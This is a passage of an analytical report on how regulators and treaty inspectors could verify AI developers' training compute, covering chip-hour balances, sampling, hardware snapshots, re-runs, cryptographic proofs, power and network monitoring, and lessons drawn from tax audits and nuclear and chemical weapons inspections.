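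They mainly address agreements between rival states, and they consider only projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. A regulator checking a company in her own country can use most of the same checks, but her job is easier because she can require the company to keep records and penalize it if it refuses.

### Counting chips and chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology, but the owners have to let the inspectors in. Inspectors could also verify roughly where a chip is by timing its responses to signals from servers in known places. This wouldn't require a visit, but it would probably require chips with better protection against tampering.

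Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips and the developer's declaration covers 30 days. Those chips had 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours available. The developer lists every job, and the hours spent on training, serving customers, testing, repairs and idling should add up to that total. If 500,000 hours are missing from the list, either somebody ran an undeclared job or the developer keeps poor records. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the servers as one way to record when the chips were active.

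A complete balance can also support a developer's claim that it carried out no training run above a threshold. Under the scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the developer would have to prove that its declared jobs account for the total capacity of its data centres and that none of them contributed to such a run.

Converting chip-hours into operations is less exact. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, the total for the month is

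10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors can count chips and hours almost exactly, but the 40% utilization figure is an estimate. If the chips actually achieved 44%, they did a tenth more work than the balance shows, which leaves about 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained.

Utilisation depends on the job, the hardware and the software, and Baker and colleagues report values from below 1% to around 90%. Inspectors can't read it directly from a meter. Training software also repeats some calculations, because repeating them can be quicker than fetching the stored results. If a run needs 10²⁵ different operations and the chips do a quarter of them twice, they carry out 1.25 × 10²⁵. An inspector who estimates operations from power use might mistake the repeated operations for hidden work.

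Baker and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this. The inspector could assume that the declared jobs ran about as efficiently as possible. She could estimate operations from power use and limit how much repetition a developer may claim. Or she could check whether each chip's power use over time looks like that of the declared job.

Assuming high efficiency is a simple rule, but it can cast suspicion on honest developers with slow software. If an honest developer achieves 40% efficiency and the inspector assumes 44%, she will calculate that the declared run needed only about 6.5 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. The other 650,000 would be enough for another 10²⁴ FLOP, and she could not tell from these figures whether the developer had used them for a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest giving slow developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, which would also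 lower their electricity bills.

The possible error grows with the number of chips. A company that runs 100,000 chips for a year at 40% utilisation does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, so a 10% error is 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirteen times the European threshold. A chip-hour balance can therefore rule out a secret run that would use much of a company's capacity, but not a smaller one that still exceeds the threshold. Even an exact total might not be enough between rival states. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that verifying only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP, would be insufficient.

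### How many entries does the inspector have to check?

A balance can add up and still be false if the developer has mislabelled some of the jobs. The inspector can't check every job, so she has to draw a sample. Suppose the developer's log has one entry per chip for every three days, which makes N = 100,000 entries for the month, and D of these are false. The inspector checks n entries at random.

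Suppose an inspector draws n of N entries at random, without replacement, and D of the N entries are false. The chance that her first draw misses the false entries is (N − D)/N. If it does, the chance that her second draw also misses them is (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of the first n fractions is the chance that she draws no false entries, and one minus that product is the chance that she draws at least one.

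An approximation is easier to use. Any particular false entry has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all D escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^D. (The true figure is slightly lower, because she never draws the same entry twice.) If she accepts a chance b of missing all of them, she needs

n = N(1 − b^(1/D)).

With b at 5%, this gives the following sample sizes.

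| False entries among 100,000 | Entries to check if every check is perfect | Entries to check if a check detects 40% of false entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 750 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 7,400 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 64,700 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

In this example, 10,000 false entries represent a tenth of the month's computing, or about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount that a 10% error in utilisation left unexplained. With 30 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A hundred false entries represent about 10²² FLOP, and the inspector needs almost a hundred times as many checks for the same chance of finding one. The sample size depends mainly on the share of false entries, not the length of the log. If the log had ten times as many entries and ten times as many false ones, 30 checks would still be enough.

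The right-hand column accounts for checks that sometimes miss a false entry. If a check detects a false entry with probability d, each false entry goes undetected with probability 1 − d × n/N, and the sample has to be larger by a factor of 1/d. With d = 0.4, checking the whole log would still miss a single false entry 60% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each false entry is detected or missed independently of the others. If the method can't recognize some kind of false entry at all, d is zero for that kind, and no sample is large enough to detect it.

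Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning for stores of uranium and plutonium. They decide how much missing material would matter, then work out how many containers would have to be empty for that much to be missing. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers of 2 kg each, and a loss of 8 kg would matter. Only four containers would have to be empty (D = 4), so the inspectors have to open about 530 for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. A large training run is easier to detect by sampling because it needs so many chips for so long. Small violations don't have this advantage, and Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able to tell them from statistical noise.

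### Shavit's proposal

To check an entry in the log, an inspector needs some evidence of what the chip was really doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system in which the chips record this evidence themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

The system starts with a directory of who owns each AI chip, because the inspector needs a complete list to sample from. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, so governments could register chips at the factory and track every later sale.

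During training, a large model's parameters are spread across many chips. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the parameters it holds and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, but in practice nobody can find a different file with the same code. The developer keeps the copy, so its model stays secret. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the inspector trusts. If the developer later alters the copy, it will no longer match the hash.

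The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order they were used, and the model's parameters at regular intervals. At first, the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.

She then draws chips at random from the directory. She can examine them in the data centre or have them sent to a neutral site. She checks that each chip's serial number is the one she asked for, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer has to name the run that produced it and supply the matching transcript. The inspector re-runs parts of the transcript to see whether it is genuine. If it is, she can work out how much compute the run used and check what data went into it.

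Shavit uses a version of the sampling formula to calculate how many chips to inspect. A chip provides useful evidence only if it took part in the run and saved at least one snapshot during the inspection period. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month (1 − e⁻³), so d is 0.95.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly spreads a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. If the chips worked at full speed, the run would occupy 314 of them, or 0.3%. By Shavit's figures, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need to examine only 60. The full-speed assumption is cautious, because a real run would need more chips and so be easier to find. However, the calculation covers only runs that reach twice the threshold, because a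 snapshot saved before a run crosses the threshold can't show that it did.

For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would rise in proportion to the number of chips. It would also rise as chips became faster, because a run of a given size would occupy fewer of them.

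The chips are the weakest part of the plan. Many existing chips lack the security features it requires. Some AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt some of these until there is a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI work. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

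### Re-running part of the training

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the original, so an inspector would repeat only short segments. The inspector starts from one set of saved parameters, trains the model on the same data for the same number of steps, and compares the result with the next saved set. If the two are close enough, the segment passes. Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for other jobs, such as regenerating a random sample of a model's answers to customers.

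The two results are rarely identical, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order, and the small differences accumulate over many steps. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a wider tolerance makes false records harder to detect.

Developers can make training exactly repeatable, but training then takes longer. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100 chips. For one common way of dividing a larger model among chips, existing repeatable methods cut the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64% to 89%.

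Storage is a smaller problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a hundred steps would require 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist publishes a hash of the saved segments after each pass through the data. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will re-run, and the scientist keeps those and deletes the rest. As with an unannounced inspection, the scientist doesn't know in advance what will be checked.

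Passing a re-run doesn't prove that the whole record is genuine. Shavit took the idea from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and researchers had already found ways to make false records pass that method's checks. Random re-runs are also a poor way to find a discrepancy confined to a few segments, for the reason shown in the bottom rows of the table above.

Later work on "proof of training data", which Baker and colleagues credit to Choi and others (2023), adds tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment. For example, a model usually predicts the data it was just trained on better than other data. If a saved model does no better on the data that the transcript lists, something is wrong. The developer also has to start from random parameters and put the data in a random order, in a way that the inspector can verify. Baker and colleagues describe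 these as powerful defences, but note that researchers have run few experiments on them and that no theory guarantees they would catch a new kind of false record.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. OpenAI's August 2026 pause concerned this kind of training, so the most studied methods would be the least useful for checking it.

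Even a successful re-run may not settle how much compute a job used. It shows that the declared training leads to the saved parameters, but the inspector also has to know whether that training needed all the declared chip-hours. A developer might understate a run to stay below a legal threshold, or overstate it to hide other work in a chip-hour balance. Baker and colleagues suggest several tests for overstatement but consider some kinds difficult to detect.

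The developer and the inspector must also agree on where to do the re-run. Developers don't want to hand over their models and data, and inspectors don't want to rely on a developer's machines. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small data centre without outside connections that both sides have secured. The inspector's tests and the developer's transcript go in, and only the verdict comes out. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

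### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted cluster. It is mathematical evidence that a calculation was done correctly, and the inspector can verify it without repeating the calculation or seeing the secret data. In principle, a developer could prove that it had trained a model exactly as declared without revealing anything else.

Producing the proof is difficult because it takes so much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that it would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the chips that finished a run in 30 days would need about 41,000 years to prove it. Of the earlier systems for proving training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, the most advanced takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a model with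 13 billion parameters. A frontier run has millions of steps and uses a much larger model.

Most such proofs also use a simplified form of arithmetic that differs slightly from the arithmetic AI chips use. A developer could therefore prove that a similar calculation was correct, but not the one its chips carried out.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer can prove selected parts of a training run instead of the whole run. In their design, published in June 2026, the developer first publishes hashes of the training data, the starting parameters and a description of the model. During training, the chips compute hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device on the network cables hashes the data passing between machines. An inspector can then pick a step and challenge the developer to prove it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and produces a proof that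 a sample of the calculations agrees with all the earlier hashes.

They estimate that this would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost would come from making the training exactly repeatable. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. Nobody has built such a system, and they list thirteen problems that researchers would have to solve first.

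The design also leaves out much of current training, because it doesn't yet cover runs spread over several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their parameters for each word. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important at the frontier.

A proof can also cover something other than compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a guarantee about a trained model's results on public text. The trainer can't substitute different parameters, change the declared design or claim a score that the model doesn't reach. This could help a regulator verify a claim about performance, but she still wouldn't know how many operations the training took.

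### Measuring power use

Inspectors could also recognize training by measuring the chips' power use from outside. During training, power use drops briefly at regular intervals, when the chips pause their heavy calculations to update the parameters. These regular drops don't occur when a model is only answering questions.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier could distinguish between training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

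Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69% on the models they tested. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognized at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after seeing the problem, an advantage an inspector would not have with a new disguise.

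In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of disguised training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

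The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large run should trigger thousands at about the same time, but this would need testing.

The detector also depends on a good reference recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out the recordings of an idle chip, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. Other flaws in the reference were more dangerous because the detector missed hidden training and raised no false alarms that would reveal the problem. Inspectors can catch some of these flaws by running a known training job and checking that the detector flags it. In one test, a working detector flagged all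 of this training, while a faulty one flagged 0.17%. Kimpson found that this check misses some faulty references, so inspectors would also have to supervise the original recording.

Both experiments identified the type of work but didn't measure the amount. An inspector could use a probe to detect training on a chip declared as serving customers, or to help confirm a pause, but not to determine whether a declared run used 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For that she would have to combine the hours of training with an estimate of utilisation, which would introduce the same uncertainty as in the chip-hour balance.

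Putting a probe on each chip would also be a large undertaking. Baker and colleagues note that an accurate system may need millions of sensors, all protected against tampering. One sensor per rack of machines would be cheaper but less precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a single meter for a whole facility could reveal undeclared training. It compares the power use expected from the declared work alone with that expected if hidden training were also running. The comparison uses a mathematical model of the chips and the meter, but a real facility would have many jobs and other machines running at the same time.

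### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors could tap the cables between them and check whether the traffic fits the declared job. According to Baker and colleagues, intercepting all the traffic would require redesigning some of the hardware next to the chips, while taps further away would capture only part of it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps at the boundary of the data centre instead. The taps hash all data that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. This is meant to make it impractical for a developer to send the results of a secret job out of the building through the tapped cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months'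 work by a small team of engineers. The related *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) mentions a similar idea that Harack and colleagues (2025) call a "digital perimeter".

Limiting the network might be simpler than monitoring it. A model can answer questions in text with little outside communication, but chips in different groups can't train together efficiently unless the connection between them is fast. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. Such a group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run.

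This would work better for verifying a pause in training than for verifying a declared total, because an inspector would only have to confirm that the limit was in place, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal what its chips were doing. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that in experiments on AI chips, restricting connections affected training and answering questions differently, as the theory predicts. It also mentions that the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the connection of a single tray of chips. Better methods of training over slow connections could weaken this approach, and Scher and Thiergart count such progress among the main difficulties for verification generally.

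### Chips that nobody declared

None of these sensors can detect a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for missing chips rather than secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and data centres can be hard to find. A developer could also spread a run over several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

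Tracking works best for new chips. Chips already sold have no verified history, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still establish where many of them are and who owns them. Satellite images, electricity records and the accounts of data-centre suppliers could help find others, but Baker and colleagues consider such evidence only a supplement because it is too easy to evade.

People may be a better source. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, one on network taps and one on physical sensors. The other three need little new technology because they rely on whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for the first version of Gemini. Many of them would probably not have known about a secret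 run, and a developer could restrict such a run to a small, loyal group. But the developer would also need people to buy, install and maintain the chips.

Whistle-blowers could also make the technical checks harder to evade, since tampering with sensors or records usually takes several people. This protection may weaken as AI systems do more of AI development, though Baker and colleagues expect that some people, such as managers and data-centre maintenance staff, would still be involved.

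### Has anyone tried these checks on a real cluster?

Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and so did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from repeatable training on eight chips. A frontier run uses thousands of chips or more, with breakdowns, interruptions and several jobs at once. Results from one chip may not carry over to such a cluster, although a large run should leave more evidence than a small one.

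The closest thing to a test on large machines comes from scientific computing. Kimpson cites several studies in which researchers identified jobs on high-performance computing systems from their power use. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything, so their results show that power use can identify jobs on such machines, but not that an inspector could rely on it against a dishonest operator.

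According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted part of the technology for keeping models secret during an inspection, working with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Security features in the chips protected both the model and the safety tests run on it. The pilot did not measure the amount of compute, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions of these features.

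For a domestic regulator, the methods that need the least new technology are counting the chips, checking a complete job log, interviewing staff and doing a few re-runs. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for missing technology. Shavit suggested that companies, non-profits and governments practise chip inspections in working data centres, partly to find out what the inspections would cost. A similar exercise with a finished training run could measure how closely a re-run matches the original and how many chip-hours an honest developer fails to account for. Inspectors would need both figures before treating a discrepancy as a sign of dishonesty.

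## Which audit findings carry over to compute?

None of the tax and pollution studies involved AI chips. A result from an Oslo restaurant is evidence about a data centre only if its cause is also present there. The 18% rise in declared wages has no counterpart in compute, but the reasons audits succeed or fail might apply.

### Unrecorded work, narrow checks and known dates

In Pakistan, audits uncovered a lot of unpaid tax but didn't change what firms declared later, possibly because auditors had little chance of finding unrecorded sales. Such sales are hard to find partly because an auditor doesn't know how many there should have been. At a declared data centre, an inspector can count the available chip-hours, and a secret run has to use some of them. She may still miss a run small enough to fit within the uncertainty about utilisation. At an undeclared site she has nothing to count, so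 she faces the same problem as the Pakistani auditors.

In Rwanda, companies declared slightly less tax after narrow audits. One conjecture is that owners learned which parts of a return the auditor ignored. Some proposed compute checks would leave similar gaps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a proof system that doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. They start with ordinary pre-training partly because every later version of a model descends from it. A developer could still train a modest model under observation and do the rest of the work in ways the system doesn't cover. The design is public, so the developer wouldn't need an inspection to discover the gap.

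Inspection dates known in advance did harm in Chile because a fish leaves no trace at the stall once it is sold. Whether they would do harm when verifying compute depends on what the inspector checks. Chips stay in place for months, but an inspector can't tell which jobs they ran in the past without a record. If tamper-proof records of those jobs last until the next visit, it hardly matters whether the date is known.

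Without such records, the interval between inspections would have to be shorter than a training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly sets its inspection interval for nuclear material by how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the typical interval as one, three or twelve months, and the agency adds visits at random times. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 modern chips would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so inspectors would have to be on site almost constantly. The United States and the Soviet Union once did something like this, posting teams of 30 monitors near missile assembly plants in each other's territory. A later treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. For compute, automatic records seem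 better than stationing inspectors on site.

### Auditors and outside records

Auditors in Gujarat passed dirty plants because the plants chose and paid them and nobody repeated their readings. The European Commission's experts avoid this problem, but the auditors in the Illinois law and the White House accord may not if developers choose and pay them. The hope of future business or jobs could also bias auditors. The firms that ran China's air monitors hoped to sell equipment to the cities. Few people can audit a frontier training run, and many of them may hope to work for an AI company later.

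Random re-checks would also deter a dishonest auditor less, because each auditor would have fewer clients. At the Gujarat rate of 20%, an auditor who invents the results for three developers has a 49% chance of being re-checked at least once (1 − 0.8³), compared with 89% for one who does so for ten plants. With so few audits, though, a second team could easily fix this by repeating part of every one.

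Of the tax findings, the evidence is strongest for third-party reporting. It works when the third party keeps its own record of the same quantity and has little reason to falsify it.

Several companies could fill that role for compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large run, and cloud providers check the notification before supplying the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip and server makers, and argues that even secret government programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. It also suggests using electricity data, which states may share more readily than other intelligence.

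However, none of these companies would report training compute itself, whereas an employer reports the same figure that the employee has to declare. A chip maker knows how many chips it sold, a cloud provider knows how many hours it rented them out, and an electricity supplier knows how much energy they used. Their records would therefore expose a developer that bought 10,000 chips and declared 5,000, but not one that declared all of them and misreported what they were used for.

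The third party also has to be willing to report. A cloud provider that earns most of its income from one developer has a strong reason to keep quiet, much like the Oslo waiter who takes part of his pay in cash. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it. The UN board adds that a developer can rent computing capacity abroad, where providers may not have to report anything.

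### Moving the work somewhere else

Of all the audit findings, the one from Ecuador seems to carry over best. Companies there that admitted to more revenue offset most of it by claiming extra costs, which the tax authority couldn't check. Developers have more alternatives than these companies did. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to concentrate large training runs in a few big data centres as long as nobody restricts them. A ban would push violators to spread the work over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that better methods of training over slow connections could also make consumer graphics chips useful. A developer might also do less training and let the finished model compute for longer when it answers. That would be legal under the European rules, so it is closer to tax avoidance than to evasion.

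Danish taxpayers who had misread a rule reported more accurately for years after an auditor corrected them. This effect may carry over to compute for a while. The rules for counting compute are new and no official standard exists, so some early declarations will probably contain honest mistakes. Inspections could correct these, but the benefit would shrink once developers knew the rules.

| Audit finding | Does it apply to compute? | Who makes the link |
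|---|---|---|
| Auditors miss unrecorded activity | Partly at declared sites, fully at hidden ones | Baker and colleagues treat hidden compute as a separate problem; the comparison with cash sales is an inference |
| Narrow audits may backfire | Probably, where a check leaves out some kinds of training | Inference |
| Known dates weaken deterrence | Only where no reliable record of past jobs exists | Inference |
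| Auditors favour clients who hire them | Where developers choose and pay their auditors | Inference |
| Third-party reports keep people honest | For numbers of chips and hours, less for their use | The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes such reports; the likely effect is an inference |
| Misreporting moves to unchecked quantities | Yes | Scher and Thiergart and Koopmanschap and Barten, without the tax evidence |
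| Correction cures honest mistakes | At first | Inference |

### What changes when inspectors can check everyone?

A tax office may audit 5% of firms a year, but so few companies train models above the European threshold that a regulator could inspect all of them every year. Much of what complicates tax audits would then disappear, because a developer couldn't hope to escape selection or feel safe after a recent inspection. The effect of inspections would depend on whether they detect violations and whether the developer declared the site at all.

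The penalty matters too, because a trained model is harder to take back than unpaid tax. Suppose a secret run is worth €1 billion to a company and the fine is €600 million, the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the company keeps the benefit, it gains €400 million even if it is certain to be caught. If the Commission instead recalls the model early enough to remove the whole gain, the company loses €600 million if caught and gains €1 billion if not. A risk-neutral company then reports honestly if the detection probability is at least 62.5%. But if the company has already used the model to build a better one, a recall may come too late to remove the gain.

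A state may care more about a military advantage than about any fine, and may protect a company that provides that advantage. It can also refuse to let inspectors in. In nuclear verification, according to Baker, the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council simply because inspectors cannot verify that it is complying, without having to prove that it is building a weapon. In practice the agency doesn't report every anomaly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the inspections support, specifies no penalty, so other governments decide what happens after a report.

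With penalties this uncertain, inspectors need to find a violation while somebody can still stop it. Suppose a developer falsely declares a six-month run at a known site. An inspector checks once a month, and each check has a 30% chance of detecting the falsehood. If the checks fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

After three months, the chance of detection is 66%. But the checks may all fail for the same reason, for example because the developer has disguised the run in a way the sensors can't detect. In that case the five later checks add nothing, and the chance stays at 30%. If the run takes place at an undeclared site, the chance is zero.

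Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has a disguise that always works, and that otherwise each check detects the run 60% of the time. One check would then catch the run 30% of the time, two would catch it 42% of the time, and six only about 50%. After two checks, the inspector would gain more from trying a different method than from repeating the same one.

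If the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation in a given month, and were independent, together they would have the same 88% chance within that single month. But network taps and power sensors fail together at a hidden site, though whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies could still reveal it.

### Nuclear inspections and the buildings next door

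Nuclear inspections are a closer comparison than tax audits, because the declarations come from states with secrets to protect and much at stake. Baker noted in 2023 that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and so would probably accept less costly inspections, though he thought the gap might narrow.

Inspections of declared nuclear sites have a very good record. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, aiming for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive kinds. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity from an inspected facility in about fifty years of comprehensive inspections. In North Korea, the first inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but diplomacy then failed to stop it from building a bomb. Pakistan's tax office also found violations that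 it couldn't do much about.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued weapons in secret facilities, which inspections of declared sites did not uncover. This looks like large-scale substitution. Nobody knows what these states would have done without inspections, but it makes sense that a government wanting a bomb would avoid the material that inspectors regularly measured.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes the failure in Iraq as a failure of completeness. A declaration is correct if inspectors can account for everything in it, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The IAEA had focused almost entirely on correctness.

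At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists secretly separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium. Routine inspections covered only agreed "strategic points" inside the declared facilities, so inspectors couldn't check the other buildings. They learned the extent of the work after the 1991 Gulf War, when a UN resolution gave them much wider access. An AI inspector who is allowed to re-run a declared training job but not to examine the other machines in the building would be in the same position.

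The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but officials came to see such requests as confrontational. Governments also gave it little help. In the year before the war, some were intercepting parts for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme but gave the agency no evidence of where to look. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that these governments may not have known themselves. In its own account of the inspections, the IAEA recalls years of press speculation and no hard information, and says that national sources held what little else existed.

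The Additional Protocol of 1997 tried to close these gaps. States that accept it must give inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site and report on related research, manufacturing and exports. Inspectors can also request access elsewhere and take samples there. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment, but the final text requires only exports. That makes it hard to repeat what worked in Uganda, where tax officials compared sellers' reports with buyers' reports. An agreement on compute could require both the seller and the buyer of AI chips to report each sale.

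Baker knows of no state that has built or run a secret nuclear fuel plant while the protocol applied to it. But he calls the protocol nearly untested, because almost no state has pursued a weapon under it. Iran is the exception, and inspectors detected undeclared activities there. The protocol is optional, so the states most likely to cheat can decline it. Proving that nothing is hidden is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force. It still relies mainly on tips from intelligence agencies to find suspicious places.

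Compute inspectors would also lack one of the protocol's best tools, environmental sampling. In Iran, samples from three suspected sites contained man-made uranium particles, which revealed undeclared work. AI chips leave no comparable residue in a building after someone removes them.

### The chemical inspections that nobody requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has also spent most of its effort on declared sites. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014. By then, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits are cooperative and are meant to verify what states have declared.

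Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of a violation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no member has ever done so. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that such a request would have been a better response to a chemical attack in Syria than the airstrikes a US-led coalition launched in 2018.

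Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared 26 locations. Its government fell in December 2024. Inspectors have visited over 20 sites since March 2025, many of them previously inaccessible, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 further sites had links to the weapons programme. In May 2026 it announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

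In both Iraq and Syria, inspectors reached many of the hidden sites only after the government had lost a war or fallen. These are only two cases, and they may be unusual, but they are a reason not to rely on a right to inspect that one government has to invoke against another. A government that asks for a challenge inspection makes a public accusation, may have to reveal how it knows, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. If an AI inspectorate routinely chose some undeclared buildings to visit, a visit would not imply an accusation, though states might refuse to agree to this.

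### How small can a hidden data centre be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of AI verification most likely to fail. They are more hopeful about tracking new chips, partly because only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors would then mainly have to search for chips that owners acquired before an agreement began.

The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

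Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such sites need large cooling plants, which look out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

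| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Visibility from a satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a month | Usually visible if nobody disguises the site |
| 1,000 | About ten months | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | About eight years | No distinctive sign |

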